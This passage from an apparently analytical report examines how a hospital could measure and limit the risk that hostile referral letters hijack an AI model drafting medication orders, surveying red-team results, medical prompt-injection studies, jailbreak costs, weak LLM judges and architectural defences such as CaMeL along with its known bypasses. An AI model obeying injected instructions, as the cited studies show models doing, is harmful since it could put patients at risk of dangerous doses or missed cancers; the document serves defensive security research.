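Suppose that a hostile letter has a 1% chance of getting a dangerous order drafted. This may sound tolerable. If attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of k letters succeeds is:

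1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If p is 1%, an attacker has a 63% chance of success with 100 letters and a 95% chance with 300. The table gives the same number, 300, for the clean tests needed to show with 95% confidence that p is below 1%, because the equation is the same. Letters cost very little, especially if the hospital accepts them by email.

Real attempts are not independent, so the formula's figure can be too high or too low. Suppose the 1% is an average over many wordings, of which one in a hundred always works and the rest never do. An attacker who sends a single wording 300 times then has only a 1% chance of success, far below the formula's figure. The figure is also too high if the 1% came from the early attempts of an attacker who tries his best ideas first, because his later attempts will be weaker.

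An attacker who never repeats a failed attempt is more likely to succeed than the formula for independent attempts suggests. Littlewood and colleagues use the example of guessing a password. If there are a hundred possible passwords, a random guess has a 1% chance of being right, and the formula gives a 63% chance of success within a hundred guesses. But a person who crosses off each failure is certain to get in by the hundredth guess. Failures can also show an attacker how to improve the next attempt, as they did for the automated attacks that Nasr and colleagues ran.

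For the hospital, the most serious error is to assume that the failure rate stays the same after the first success. The formula gives only the chance of at least one breach. An attacker who has found a letter that works will probably send it again, and may sell it, so breaches come in clusters with little further effort, as Littlewood and colleagues expected for some weaknesses. If the hospital multiplied 1% by the number of hostile letters, it would expect ten breaches from a thousand letters. There could be several hundred if the first success comes at letter 100 and the attacker keeps using it.

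So the formula probably overestimates the risk from a lazy attacker and underestimates it from one who learns. The hospital can't control which kind it faces, so neither 63% nor 95% is an upper limit. Experiments in which attackers retried are a better guide to how fast the risk rises, and they belong with security testing.

### After 3,000 clean letters

If the hospital runs 3,000 randomly chosen past referral letters through the assistant and its pharmacists find no dangerous drafts, it can be 95% confident that fewer than about one ordinary letter in a thousand leads to one. If 20,000 letters arrive each year, up to 20 dangerous drafts a year would still be consistent with the test. This tells the hospital roughly how many dangerous drafts its pharmacists may have to catch. The supplier's next update to the model may invalidate the result.

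To see what the test leaves open, let q be the share of letters that are hostile. Let o be the chance of a dangerous draft from an ordinary letter and a the chance from a hostile one. The overall rate is:

d = (1 − q)o + qa

The test puts a limit on d only for the past value of q. If one past letter in 100,000 was hostile, the sample had a 97% chance of containing none. Even if the assistant obeyed every hostile letter it received (a = 1), the hospital would almost certainly have got the same clean result. A sample a hundred times larger would include only about three hostile letters, all written before the assistant existed. An attacker can raise q by sending more hostile letters and raise a by writing better ones.

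The hospital could test 3,000 attack letters instead. If none caused a failure, the result would put an upper limit on a, but only for attacks drawn in the same way as those 3,000.

Failure rates remain appropriate for the pump's dose limit, because an attacker's intent doesn't make a sensor wear out faster. But an attacker can still raise the risk by making excessive orders reach the pump more often. HSE warns that failures elsewhere can raise the demand rate on a safety function and with it the chance of a dangerous outcome. Suppose the hospital expected one excessive order a year to reach the pump. If the limit breaks, months may pass before the next such order arrives, and a technician may well repair the limit first. An attacker who gets an excessive order past the pharmacist every day will reach the pump within a day of the limit breaking. The limit is then no longer a low-demand function,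 so its original failure figure no longer describes the risk.

### Measuring effort instead of time

Littlewood and colleagues wanted to keep using probability but replace time with the effort an attacker spends. A system that nobody attacks can run indefinitely without a breach, so hours of operation are weak evidence of its security. Effort covers money, time, skill and experience, and can include the size of a bribe. It also includes work done away from the target, such as practising on another copy of the system.

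If E is the effort needed for the next breach, the system's security function is:

R(e) = P(E > e)

R(e) is the probability that the system is still unbreached after attackers have spent effort e. How much effort they will spend in a year depends more on who wants something from the hospital than on how the assistant works. Separating the two is an advantage because the supplier could be responsible for R, and the hospital could then estimate the effort from what it knows about patients who want opioids and about extortionists.

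R is hard to specify. The simplest assumption is that an attack is equally likely to succeed in every hour of effort, however many hours have already failed. If the mean effort to breach the assistant is 200 hours, it would resist a ten-hour attacker 95% of the time and all thirty such attackers 22% of the time. But the thirty are hardly more dangerous than one if they all try the same few tricks, and they could be more dangerous than the 22% implies if they share what they learn. Littlewood and colleagues raise this problem but don't claim to solve it. They were also unsure whether R falls to zero with unlimited effort. For language models, the theorem of Wolf and colleagues suggests that it does, wherever the theorem's assumptions hold.

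Littlewood and colleagues called for experiments with "tame" attackers. They advised starting with systems that need only modest security, because only those would suffer enough breaches to study. *On measurement of operational security* (Brocklehurst, Littlewood and colleagues) describes a pilot experiment on whether anyone could collect data from such experiments, and *Towards operational measures of computer security* (Olovsson, Jonsson and colleagues, 1995) reports two experiments on measuring effort and reward.

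The biggest difficulty at the hospital is that attacks can be reused. Someone might spend 200 hours writing a letter that works, and the next person might copy it from a website in two minutes. An estimate of the effort needed therefore applies only to attacks that nobody has published yet. The estimate could still help the hospital compare two assistants or notice that a new version has become easier to break.

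### Grading attackers without a probability

The hospital could also state which attackers the assistant should withstand, instead of using probabilities. A low grade of protection might cover a patient with no special skill who copies a trick from the internet, while a high grade might cover a well-funded team with months to work. IEC 62443, for industrial control systems, and ISO/SAE 21434, for road vehicles, both contain grades related to an attacker's capability.

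Grades make people decide whom they are defending against without requiring them to invent a number. Aviation offers some support for this approach, since DO-178C calls for good development practice instead of a software failure rate, and Daniels and Tudor think this scepticism about such rates is justified.

Littlewood and Strigini criticised this approach as it appeared in an earlier version of the standard. On their reading, aviation required a very low failure probability that nobody could demonstrate, so the standard accepted an insufficient substitute. Littlewood and colleagues make a similar criticism of the US Defense Department's 1985 Orange Book, which ranked computer systems by the safeguards in their design and development. A higher rank didn't establish that a system was harder to break into in use. A grade based on attackers is closer to what the hospital wants to know, but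 the same criticism applies if an assessor awards it because the system has the right safeguards, without finding out whether such an attacker fails.

Language models also make it harder to separate attackers into grades by skill. Once a skilled attacker publishes a letter that works, an unskilled patient can send it, so an assistant that previously withstood unskilled patients may no longer do so. The hospital also cannot combine a grade with the pump's probability of failure on demand to calculate the risk to a patient. A grade can define which attackers a claim covers, but someone still has to judge how likely the claim is to be true.

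### Probability as a stated belief

Littlewood and colleagues treat probability as a person's degree of belief given what that person knows. The owner of a system doesn't know which attack is coming, and the attacker doesn't know which attack will work, so they can reasonably give different probabilities for the same breach. On this view, the hospital can use a probability without a long run of identical attacks, as long as an assessor states a belief, gives reasons for it and revises it when evidence arrives.

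The 3,000 clean letters are only weak evidence that the assistant resists hostile ones. Suppose an assessor thinks it equally likely that the assistant obeys every hostile letter and that it obeys none. A clean sample was 97% likely if it obeys them all and, ignoring ordinary mistakes, certain if it obeys none. By Bayes' theorem, the assessor's belief that it obeys them should therefore fall only from 50% to 49%. The results of Nasr and colleagues should change that belief a great deal, because capable people broke all twelve of the defences they attacked.

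Some people object to stating beliefs as numbers because a guess can then look like a measurement. Littlewood and Strigini report that some practitioners they respect consider probabilities for design faults a dangerous temptation to self-delusion. They reply that the uncertainty exists whether or not anyone quantifies it, and that quantifying it may reveal how weak the grounds for confidence are. This reply is convincing as long as the hospital keeps its reasons next to the number. A bare "2% a year" in a risk register would be worse than no number, because the next reader might take it for a failure rate.

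The most workable answer for the hospital combines parts of all three. The hospital should specify what the attacker has, for instance an account with the same model supplier, a week to practise and fifty letters to send. It can then state a belief about that attacker only. An assessor might reasonably start with a 90% probability that such an attacker gets at least one wrong-drug order drafted. Someone else may argue for 60% or 99%, and the two can discuss the evidence. At 90%, the hospital has to assume that the draft will reach the pharmacist. To justify a much lower figure, it would need results from people who tried hard to succeed with the same access, time and number of letters.

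## What security testing can and cannot show

Red teamers attack a system at its owner's request. If the hospital hired some, it would get back the letters that worked and probably a percentage. The same assistant can look nearly immune or highly vulnerable, depending on what that percentage measures.

### A percentage of what?

Suppose the testers pick ten harmful orders they want the assistant to draft, and write 100 different letters for each. Two letters work for each order, or 20 of the 1,000. Ten of those 20 contain the same paragraph with only the drug changed. One tester wrote that paragraph in her sixth hour, before anything else had worked.

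| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Success per attempt | 20 of 1,000 letters (2%) |
| Success per task, counting only the first letter | 0 of 10 orders |
| Success per task after 100 attempts | 10 of 10 orders |
| Expert time to a first success | 6 hours |
| Reach of the best attack | 10 of 10 orders |

A vendor would quote the first row, but a patient extortionist would get a result closer to the third. The last row is probably the most worrying, because an attacker can reuse the same paragraph for every order by changing the drug. The rate per attempt also depends on how many hopeless letters the testers sent. Another 9,000 failures would have lowered it to 0.2% without making the assistant any safer.

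"After k attempts" is ambiguous too. Testers may send the same text k times, which measures how much the model's output varies between runs, or they may send k different texts, which also measures how inventive the testers are. A real attacker can try different texts and send each one repeatedly.

Testers can also estimate what it costs to find the first successful attack. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026) reports the cost of finding universal jailbreaks, which FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, defines as those that work on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a field. Its team combined over 60 published techniques into 1,500 attacks on each of four models. A universal jailbreak cost about $58 to find on Grok 4.5 and $278 on Gemini 3.1 Pro. The team found none on Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, so FAR.AI puts the cost for those models above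 $14,200. That minimum applies only to people who search the way FAR.AI did, and someone with an unpublished technique might pay far less. A figure in expert hours has the same limitation. If skilled testers fail for forty hours, the hospital still doesn't know how long attackers with other methods would need.

### Results for agents

The same model can score much worse on a security test when the attacks change. The clearest example, though now old, is *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, published in January 2025 by the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) at NIST. CAISI tested an agent built on the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet using AgentDojo, a public set of simulated workplaces in which an agent has an honest task to do and meets an attack in the data. The strongest attack that came with AgentDojo succeeded in 11% of cases. CAISI and red teamers from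 the UK AI Security Institute then wrote new attacks for this model, developing them on some tasks and testing them on others. The best of these succeeded in 81% of cases. The new attacks also worked in three other simulated workplaces that the testers hadn't used while writing them.

CAISI then tested five attack goals separately, ranging from sending a harmless email to copying a user's files, deleting the originals and demanding a ransom. The average success rate was 57% on one attempt and 80% when the testers tried each attack 25 times. Some goals were well above 57% and others well below. Running a malicious program was among the worst because it succeeded often and could let an attacker do almost anything else. A hospital should want separate results for each type of failure, because an average that combines rude replies with fatal dosing errors is of little use to it.

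Public competitions bring in more attackers than any one institute employs. In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026), 464 participants made 272,000 attempts against 13 models in 41 scenarios, and 8,648 attempts (about 3%) succeeded. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and participants beat every model at least once. Some families of attack worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on several developers' models. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports that attacks that beat the more robust models tended to work on the weaker ones, but not the other way round. The hospital could therefore learn something about a weak model from attacks on a strong one, but it would learn little from seeing a strong model resist attacks written for a weak one.

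Developers also publish their own test results in system cards, the documents that accompany a new model, and journalists and outside testers have published others. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports results from a benchmark by Gray Swan, the security firm that hosted the competition. SC Media's *Cisco study finds major frontier models susceptible to multi-turn prompt injection attacks* covers tests in which the user either sends one message or keeps adapting over a conversation. Help Net Security's *GPT-Red beat human red teamers on a prompt injection test* (2026) describes an attacking model that OpenAI trains to find injections. Each model below has two results, one of which would reassure a buyer more than the other.

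| Model | More reassuring result | Less reassuring result | Source of the less reassuring result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.5% of attempts in the competition | 63% within 100 attempts on Gray Swan's benchmark | The Decoder |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0% over 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment | 78.6% within 200 attempts through a graphical interface, without safeguards | VentureBeat |
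| GPT-5.4 | 2.7% of attacks in a single message | 24.7% of attacks over several messages | SC Media |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections | 20.0% within 15 attempts on an indirect-injection benchmark | Schneier on Security |

Both results in each pair can be true because the tests used different attacks, goals and settings. Opus 4.6 did better with its safeguards on, but attackers still got through 57.1% of the time by the 200th attempt.

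The Opus 4.5 benchmark also shows that repeated attempts are far from independent. A single attempt succeeded 4.7% of the time. The retry formula, which assumes independence, predicts 38% after ten attempts and 99% after a hundred, but the measured figures were 33.6% and 63%. Presumably some scenarios resisted every attempt and others failed within the first few. This helps a hospital only if the attacker's goal is one that the model reliably resists.

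The newest models do much better. The Opus 5 system card, which Schneier on Security quotes, gives attack success rates of 0.2% on one attempt and 2.0% within 15, compared with 0.5% and 5.5% for Opus 4.8. Anthropic was reporting on its own product, but Gray Swan has since published a tracker of independent tests. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, attackers compromised Google's Gemini 4 Argon 2.3% of the time within 15 attacks, with Anthropic's models close behind, and Nvidia's open Nemotron 3.5 Super VL 94.3% of the time. The choice of model therefore greatly affects the hospital's security.

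No attack on Opus 5 succeeded in 129 browser scenarios, but by the 3/n rule, the true success rate could still be as high as 2.3% for scenarios and attackers of the same kind.

### The medical studies

None of those benchmarks covered prescribing. In their main test, Lee and colleagues attacked GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite and Claude 3 Haiku in 108 conversations with simulated patients, and the models made dangerous recommendations in 102 of them. The attack worked every time on the first two models and in 30 of 36 conversations with Haiku, which refused to recommend thalidomide in all three attempts. When the simulated patient later asked whether the treatment was safe, the follow-up advice still contained the bad recommendation in 75 of the 108 conversations, so asking the model to check itself would have been a poor safeguard.

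The experiment was controlled but not randomised. In 45 of the 102 successes, the models recommended red ginseng, a herbal remedy. This can be a serious mistake for a patient who is bleeding or having cancer treatment, but it is far less serious than recommending thalidomide. The breakdown by severity also needs caution, because five scenarios rated as extremely harmful, each run three times on three models, should give 45 conversations, yet Lee and colleagues report 33 successes out of 36. For the flagship models, even five successes in five runs are consistent with any true success rate above about 55%, at 95% confidence.

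*Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology* tested models that read images as well as text. The researchers took scans, photographs and tissue slides from 18 patients with confirmed cancers. They added instructions, some nearly invisible, to report that nothing was wrong, and made 594 attacks in all.

| Model | Cancers missed without the attack | Cancers missed with the attack | Attack success rate |
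|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 35% | 70% | 33% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 17% | 57% | 40% |
| GPT-4o | 22% | 89% | 67% |
| Reka Core | 41% | 92% | 51% |

The attack success rate here is roughly the difference between the other two columns, so it leaves out cancers that the model would have missed anyway. This is a fair measure of what the attacker achieved, but a patient would care more that GPT-4o missed 89% of the cancers.

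Those models date from 2024, and researchers have since tested newer ones. In *Prompt injection attacks on vision-language models for surgical decision support*, Zhang, Qadir and colleagues (2026) used 100 surgical video clips and found that injected text cut the accuracy of Gemini 2.5 Pro from 80% to 45%, and that of o4-mini-high from 65% to 21%. *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026) covers simulated medical agents running on models including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Attempts to extract unnecessary personal details were among the least successful. Attempts to distort a clinical decision, which would concern a hospital more, were harder for the models to detect because they often looked like plausible medicine.

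*The Model Knows Better* (2026) comes closest to testing a poisoned referral letter. It adds a passage arguing for a wrong answer to the end of a patient's record. An attack counts as successful only if a model that was right before the attack switches to the answer the attacker chose, so ordinary mistakes don't inflate the success rate. The study tested open models, including Qwen3.8-27B. None of these medical studies covers GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5 or Gemini 4. If the hospital bought one of those, it would have encouraging results from tests on browser and office tasks, and would have to guess how far they apply to medication orders.

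Not every successful attack harms a patient. *MPIB* (2026) tested 13 models on a set of 9,697 medical cases and reported the rate of successful attacks separately from the rate of serious clinical harm. The two rates can diverge, and with indirect injection more of the failures were only moderately harmful. A hospital that looked only at the rate of successful attacks could rank two models in the wrong order.

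### Why a good result can mislead

The most familiar problem is testing with a fixed set of attacks. This produced the 11% attack success rate in CAISI's test and most of the near-zero rates that Nasr and colleagues overturned with adaptive attacks. Readers can't always tell whether a paper used fixed or adaptive attacks. In *From Models to Services*, Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) coded 120 security studies, including 50 defences, partly for whether the evaluators had used adaptive attacks. When two of them coded the same 30 papers, they agreed less on that question than on any other.

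Small tests also limit what security testing can show. *Why Trust Your Agent?* (2026) tested a healthcare application with 20 attack scenarios for each route into it, running each scenario once per model and workflow. Building attacks for the actual application was sensible, and more than most evaluators do. But even if all 20 attacks on a route had failed, the true success rate could still have been about 14%.

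Test results also depend on how strong the testers are. Help Net Security reports that GPT-Red beat GPT-5.1 in 84% of one set of scenarios, while human red teamers beat it in only a small share. Anyone who saw only the human results would have thought GPT-5.1 fairly safe. In the twelve-defence study, humans did better than the automated search, so neither kind of tester gives an upper limit on what attackers can do. OpenAI keeps GPT-Red to itself, so the hospital can't use it, but an attacker with enough money might train something similar. The 0.05% for GPT-5.6 Sol is also less impressive than it looks, because OpenAI trains its models on GPT-Red's attacks.

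Testers also have to decide whether each attack worked. There can be thousands of long answers to mark, so researchers usually give the job to another language model, called a judge. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), a study of jailbreaks, compared the verdicts of four widely used judges with human labels for 6,642 answers from four open models. On a set balanced between harmful and harmless answers, the judges were only slightly more accurate than chance.

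That result is limited because people labelled only answers that a fifth judge had already flagged as harmful. The sample therefore left out the plain refusals that any judge would get right. It also can't show how many harmful answers the fifth judge missed, which is the error a hospital should worry about most. The paper's counts and percentages are also inconsistent about whether 22% or 78% of the labelled answers were really harmful. Still, simple arithmetic can show the problem it describes. Suppose a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers, and an attack program generates up to 100 answers to each request, stopping when the judge flags one. Even if the attack never works, it will be counted as successful on 63% of requests. In one comparison, an attack of this type had the highest success rate before the researchers corrected for false alarms and the lowest afterward.

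Adding more judges helped little, since they often agreed on the same wrong verdict. The hospital can mostly avoid this problem because its assistant produces an order with a drug, a dose and a rate, which ordinary code can compare with the order a pharmacist wrote for the same patient. The code would also catch an omitted drug, which a judge may miss when reading a fluent draft.

A good result can also be out of date or apply to a different configuration. In Cisco's tests, the success rate of attacks on Grok 4.1 Fast fell from 88.3% to 43.5% when the testers switched on its reasoning mode. Cisco found no mention of this kind of variation in any public benchmark or model card, according to Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (2026). Anthropic found that Opus 5 handled harmful requests better on its consumer site, where the system prompt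 contains safety instructions, than through the bare programming interface, which a hospital's supplier would probably use. Published figures can also be wrong. OpenAI (2026) revised GPT-6 Astra's scores on a health benchmark in September because its earlier evaluations had been misconfigured.

Attacks change even when the configuration stays the same, so a model that passed a test in January has not been tested against newer ones. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Gray Swan's injection competition ran six times between the last quarter of 2025 and August 2026. iAfrica reports a warning from Zico Kolter, the firm's chief scientist, that attackers have moved on to long, code-like passages that models mistake for real instructions.

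### Proof instead of testing

Testers can report only on attacks that somebody tried. Certified robustness, by contrast, is a mathematical guarantee that a model's output will stay the same for every input in a defined set, including inputs nobody has thought of. The idea comes from image classifiers, where the set is usually every picture that differs from the original by less than some small amount. These pictures look the same to a person, so the classifier should give them all the same answer.

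Language models can have guarantees of this kind in special cases. Suppose the assistant's search returns ten web pages about the maximum dose of a drug. Ordinary code shows the model one page at a time, collects ten answers and takes the most common. If the leading answer has a votes and the runner-up has b, an attacker who controls t of the pages can at worst move t votes from one to the other. The leader still wins if:

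a − t > b + t, or t < (a − b)/2

With eight votes against two, the result is guaranteed to stay the same however cleverly an attacker rewrites any two pages. The proof depends on the model giving the same answer each time it reads an unaltered page, and it doesn't cover the possibility that the eight pages were wrong to begin with.

It doesn't help with the referral letter, because there is only one. For a single text, an engineer can build a filter that checks the letter and every version of it with up to d words deleted, and blocks the letter if any version looks malicious. An attacker who disguises a known attack by inserting up to d words will fail, because one of the versions is the original attack. But if d is three, a 500-word letter has more than 20 million versions to check. The guarantee also covers only disguised copies of texts that the filter already recognises, not new attacks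 written from scratch.

The main difficulty, which faster computers wouldn't solve, is that a small change to a letter can greatly change its meaning. If the doctor inserts "no" before "penicillin allergy", that one word may well change what the assistant should order. An assistant certified to produce the same order after any one-word edit would have to ignore whether the patient has an allergy. Engineers can say in advance which changes to an image shouldn't matter, but nobody has an equivalent rule for free text. In any case, the attacker writes the whole letter, so there is no harmless original to compare it with.

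### What the hospital could claim

After testing the assistant itself, the hospital might be able to write something like this:

> Between 2 and 13 November 2026, ten separate teams tried to get version 4.2 of the assistant to draft any of 20 listed wrong orders. Each team had an account with the model's supplier, 40 hours of work and 50 letters. No team succeeded.

"Version 4.2" has to cover the model, system prompt, tools, filters and settings such as reasoning mode, because changing any one of them can change the result substantially. The list of orders fixes what counts as a success before testing starts. The claim includes the attacker's budget because "no team succeeded" could otherwise mean that the teams tried for only an afternoon.

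The claim supports only a loose upper bound on the probability that an attacker succeeds. Letters from one team are not independent of each other, so the hospital should count the ten teams, not the 500 letters. If the teams are a fair sample of attackers of this kind, the same calculation as for clean tests lets the hospital be 95% confident that fewer than about one in four such attackers would succeed. To get below 1%, it would need about 300 teams, which no hospital will pay for.

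This is still far more informative than 3,000 clean referral letters. An assessor who was 90% sure that such an attacker would get the model to draft a wrong order now has good reason to be less sure. They have much less reason to change their mind about an attacker with 400 hours, or about what will happen after the supplier's next update.

A successful attack would have been easier to interpret. If even one team had got a wrong order drafted, the hospital would know that an attacker with this budget can succeed, and that the pharmacist has to be ready for such drafts. The supplier would probably offer to train the model against the letter that worked. A second test with that letter would then produce no wrong order, and the hospital would need new teams to find out whether anything else had improved.

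## Limiting the damage with safeguards outside the model

Instead of estimating how often a hostile letter will hijack the assistant, the hospital can assume that every one does. David C writes that a successful injection can be as bad as giving the attacker direct access to the model's tools. The hospital can therefore work out how an attacker with the assistant's permissions could harm patients, then change those permissions, and the equipment they give access to, until the possible harm is tolerable.

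The safety claim is then about something conventional, such as the pump's maximum rate, which depends on a sensor, fairly simple code and a motor. Engineers can inspect and test these parts and estimate how often they fail. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) argues for this approach for agents in general. It conjectures that persistent attackers will always evade defences that rely on the model, and proposes enforcing security policies at the point where the agent acts.

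### Less to read and fewer permissions

The easiest measure is to stop the model reading text it doesn't need. The hospital could replace the assistant's web search with a drug reference that its own pharmacists maintain, and would lose very little. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) suggests a similar restriction for a booking assistant, which can check when the user is free but can't read the descriptions of calendar events, where someone might have hidden an instruction.

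The referral letter is harder to deal with because the assistant's job is to read it. The hospital could instead ask clinics to fill in a form, with the drug chosen from a list and the dose entered as a number. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues consider a chatbot that summarises a patient's symptoms for a doctor, and conclude that a summary with no free-text fields cannot carry an injection. A form can still contain a false weight. Many referrals also include information that no form has a box for, such as a patient's odd reaction to a drug years ago, so doctors would soon ask for a comments field, which could again carry an injection.

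If the model has to read a stranger's text, the hospital can limit what the model may do afterwards. David C recommends a rule, taken from a discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista, that a model processing someone's text should drop to that person's privileges. If the text comes from several people, the model should keep only the privileges of the least trusted. An outside clinic may ask the hospital to start a drug, but it may not approve the order, open another patient's record or edit the pump limits, so the assistant shouldn't be able to do those things after reading the clinic's letter.

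Ordinary code has to enforce the rule. It can withdraw permissions when the letter enters the prompt and restore them only in a new session that starts without the letter. ASD's ACSC and its partners warn against checking permissions only at startup, because an attacker can later exploit permissions that are out of date. In one of their scenarios, a procurement agent has broad access to financial systems, and an attacker can approve payments by compromising a minor tool connected to the agent.

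Taken literally, the rule is too strict for the hospital. The clinic has no right to browse the patient's hospital record, but the assistant needs both the record and the letter to draft a sensible order. The hospital could let the assistant read that one record as long as it can't send anything outside the hospital afterwards. An attacker could still influence the draft but could not receive the patient's data.

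### Six design patterns

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe six design patterns based on the principle that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any harmful action. The patterns apply this principle to different degrees, but all six would work even if the model obeyed every injected instruction it read.

| Pattern | How it restricts the model | What hostile text can still change |
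|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees their results | Which action it picks, if the attacker writes the request |
| Plan then execute | The model fixes its list of actions before it reads untrusted text | The contents of those actions, such as the body of an email |
| Map-reduce | A separate copy of the model reads each document and gives a restricted answer, such as yes or no | The answer for the attacker's own document |
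| Dual LLM | One model plans and uses tools without reading untrusted text, and another reads the text but has no tools | The values that the second model returns |
| Code then execute | The planning model writes a whole program before any untrusted text arrives | The data that the program handles |
| Context minimisation | Software removes the user's request from the prompt before the model writes its reply | The first step, such as what the model looks up |

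The last column shows how much risk would remain for a hospital. In one case study, a chatbot answers questions about medicines by displaying passages from official leaflets. A malicious user can't make it invent a dose, but may be able to make it leave out a warning about who shouldn't take the drug. In another, an assistant organises files. Even if its plan allows it only to search for files and move them, an injection could make it find sensitive files and move them to a public drive.

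Each pattern also rules out some tasks. An agent that fixes its plan in advance can't easily handle a job whose second step depends on what it finds in the first. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues accept this limitation and recommend building agents for specific applications, usually with several patterns combined. They doubt that general-purpose agents built on the current kind of language model can offer reliable guarantees.

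### CaMeL, step by step

The best-known system of this type is CaMeL, which Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues introduced in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). It follows the code-then-execute pattern and adds checks on where data came from. If the hospital rebuilt its assistant this way, a pharmacist might ask it to draft an order from patient 4417's referral. A privileged model would receive this request and a description of the tools, but not the letter. It would then write a program along these lines:

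```
letter  = get_referral(4417)
request = quarantined_model("Extract the drug, dose and rate", letter)
draft_order(4417, request.drug, request.dose, request.rate)
```

A conventional software interpreter runs the program. At the second line, it gives the letter to a quarantined model, which has no tools and can only return values. The privileged model never sees those values. A hidden instruction in the letter can change the dose that the quarantined model returns, but it can't add a fourth line that opens someone else's record, because the privileged model finished writing the program before any model read the letter. If the program has branches, the letter may affect which one runs but can't create a new one.

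The interpreter also labels each value with its origin and who may see it. A value calculated from the dose and the patient's weight inherits the labels of both. Before each tool call, it checks the labels against a policy. For instance, a policy can stop the program from emailing private data to someone with no right to read it. The hospital could add a policy that any dose taken from a letter must lie within a range its pharmacists have set for that drug.

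According to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), CaMeL stops nearly all the attacks in AgentDojo and performs its tasks about as well as other agents. Later reruns confirmed the security but found a much larger loss in task performance. *SecureClaw* (2026) tested CaMeL on all of AgentDojo to compare it with the paper's own system. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) tested it on the banking tasks, running each of 16 tasks three times without attacks. Some of that paper's runs under attack did not finish, so the table counts only those that did.

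| Test of CaMeL | Successful attacks | Honest tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| SecureClaw, all of AgentDojo | 0 of 629 | 29 of 97 (30%) |
| Garby and colleagues, banking, GPT-5.2, policies off | 1 of 240 | 32 of 48 (67%) |
| Garby and colleagues, banking, GPT-5.2, policies on | 0 of 231 | 18 of 48 (38%) |

The SecureClaw figure warrants some caution, because SecureClaw's developers had to adapt CaMeL's code to run the test and had an interest in the comparison. Their own system completed 59 of the 97 tasks. But Garby and colleagues also found a large loss, which came from switching the policies on in their test. Some banking tasks require using information from an untrusted file to decide a payment, which strict policies forbid.

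Even without policies, the privileged model has to write its program without seeing the data first. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of this on a set of multi-step professional tasks. CaMeL reduced the completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, but by only 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. The reduction may therefore shrink as models improve.

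### The attack that CaMeL can't recognise

Garby and colleagues paired each banking task with nine attacks. In 97 of the 144 pairs, the attack needed a tool that would never appear in a program written for the task, so it would usually fail even without policies. In the other 47, a normal program for the task could also carry out the attack. Drafting medication orders is like those 47 pairs, because the program has to include an order.

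Garby and colleagues also built their own agent, which lets its planning model mark particular untrusted data as acceptable for a sensitive action. It completed about as many tasks as CaMeL did without policies and resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks. In both failures, the user had asked the agent to read a file and make the payment described there, and the attacker had replaced the file. When they removed the agent's ability to accept untrusted data, the attack failed, but the agent could no longer complete the task with the genuine file either. The CaMeL team encountered the same case and excluded it from the attacks their system is meant to stop.

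The referral letter is almost exactly this case, because the pharmacist asks the assistant to read a document and draft what it requests. CaMeL can limit the effects of a hostile letter to one patient's draft, which is a big improvement on an assistant that could open any record or message any ward. But CaMeL can't distinguish a wrong dose from a correct one if both come from the letter and fall within the permitted range.

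The interpreter can also have bugs. Garby and colleagues found that an untrusted value became trusted when a CaMeL program inserted it into a longer piece of text. In the hospital, a dose could lose its label this way and skip the check on doses from letters. The researchers also found that an attacker could extract a secret one bit at a time through the loop that retries failed programs. Unlike prompt injection, these are ordinary bugs that programmers can fix. Garby and colleagues proved the security properties of their own interpreter in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. The proofs assume that developers label data sources correctly and keep the checks on sensitive tools, and they don't cover data that the planning model has accepted.

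Protection can fail when several agents work together, even if CaMeL secures each one. Peters-Gill and colleagues asked three agents to send a colleague a summary of job applicants. One agent retrieved the data, which contained an injection, and a coordinating agent passed the summary to a third as part of an instruction. The third agent's privileged model therefore treated the injection as a trusted request and emailed the applicants' details to an outsider. The same failure could occur in a hospital if one agent summarised letters and another wrote orders. Peters-Gill and colleagues fixed the problem by giving agents a separate channel for data, which the receiving agent's privileged model can't read. In a larger test with five models and no policies, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent and never with the separate channel.

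All these results come from research code and simulated tasks, and by October 2026 there was little public evidence of CaMeL in production use. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) proposes changes to make it suitable for businesses, including a simpler programming language that would be easier to analyse. One of CaMeL's designers, Ilia Shumailov, now lists his affiliation as AI Sequrity Company, so commercial versions may be coming. A hospital that adopted the design now would probably have to do much of the engineering and testing itself.

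### Taking control from a pilot

Aircraft and industrial plants have used safeguards of this kind for much longer. In May 2016, a student pilot passed out over Arizona while turning his F-16 at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. An automatic system then detected that it was about to crash, levelled the wings and pulled up less than 3,000 feet above the ground. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) uses this rescue to introduce run-time assurance, in which a monitor overrides the main controller whenever safety requires it.

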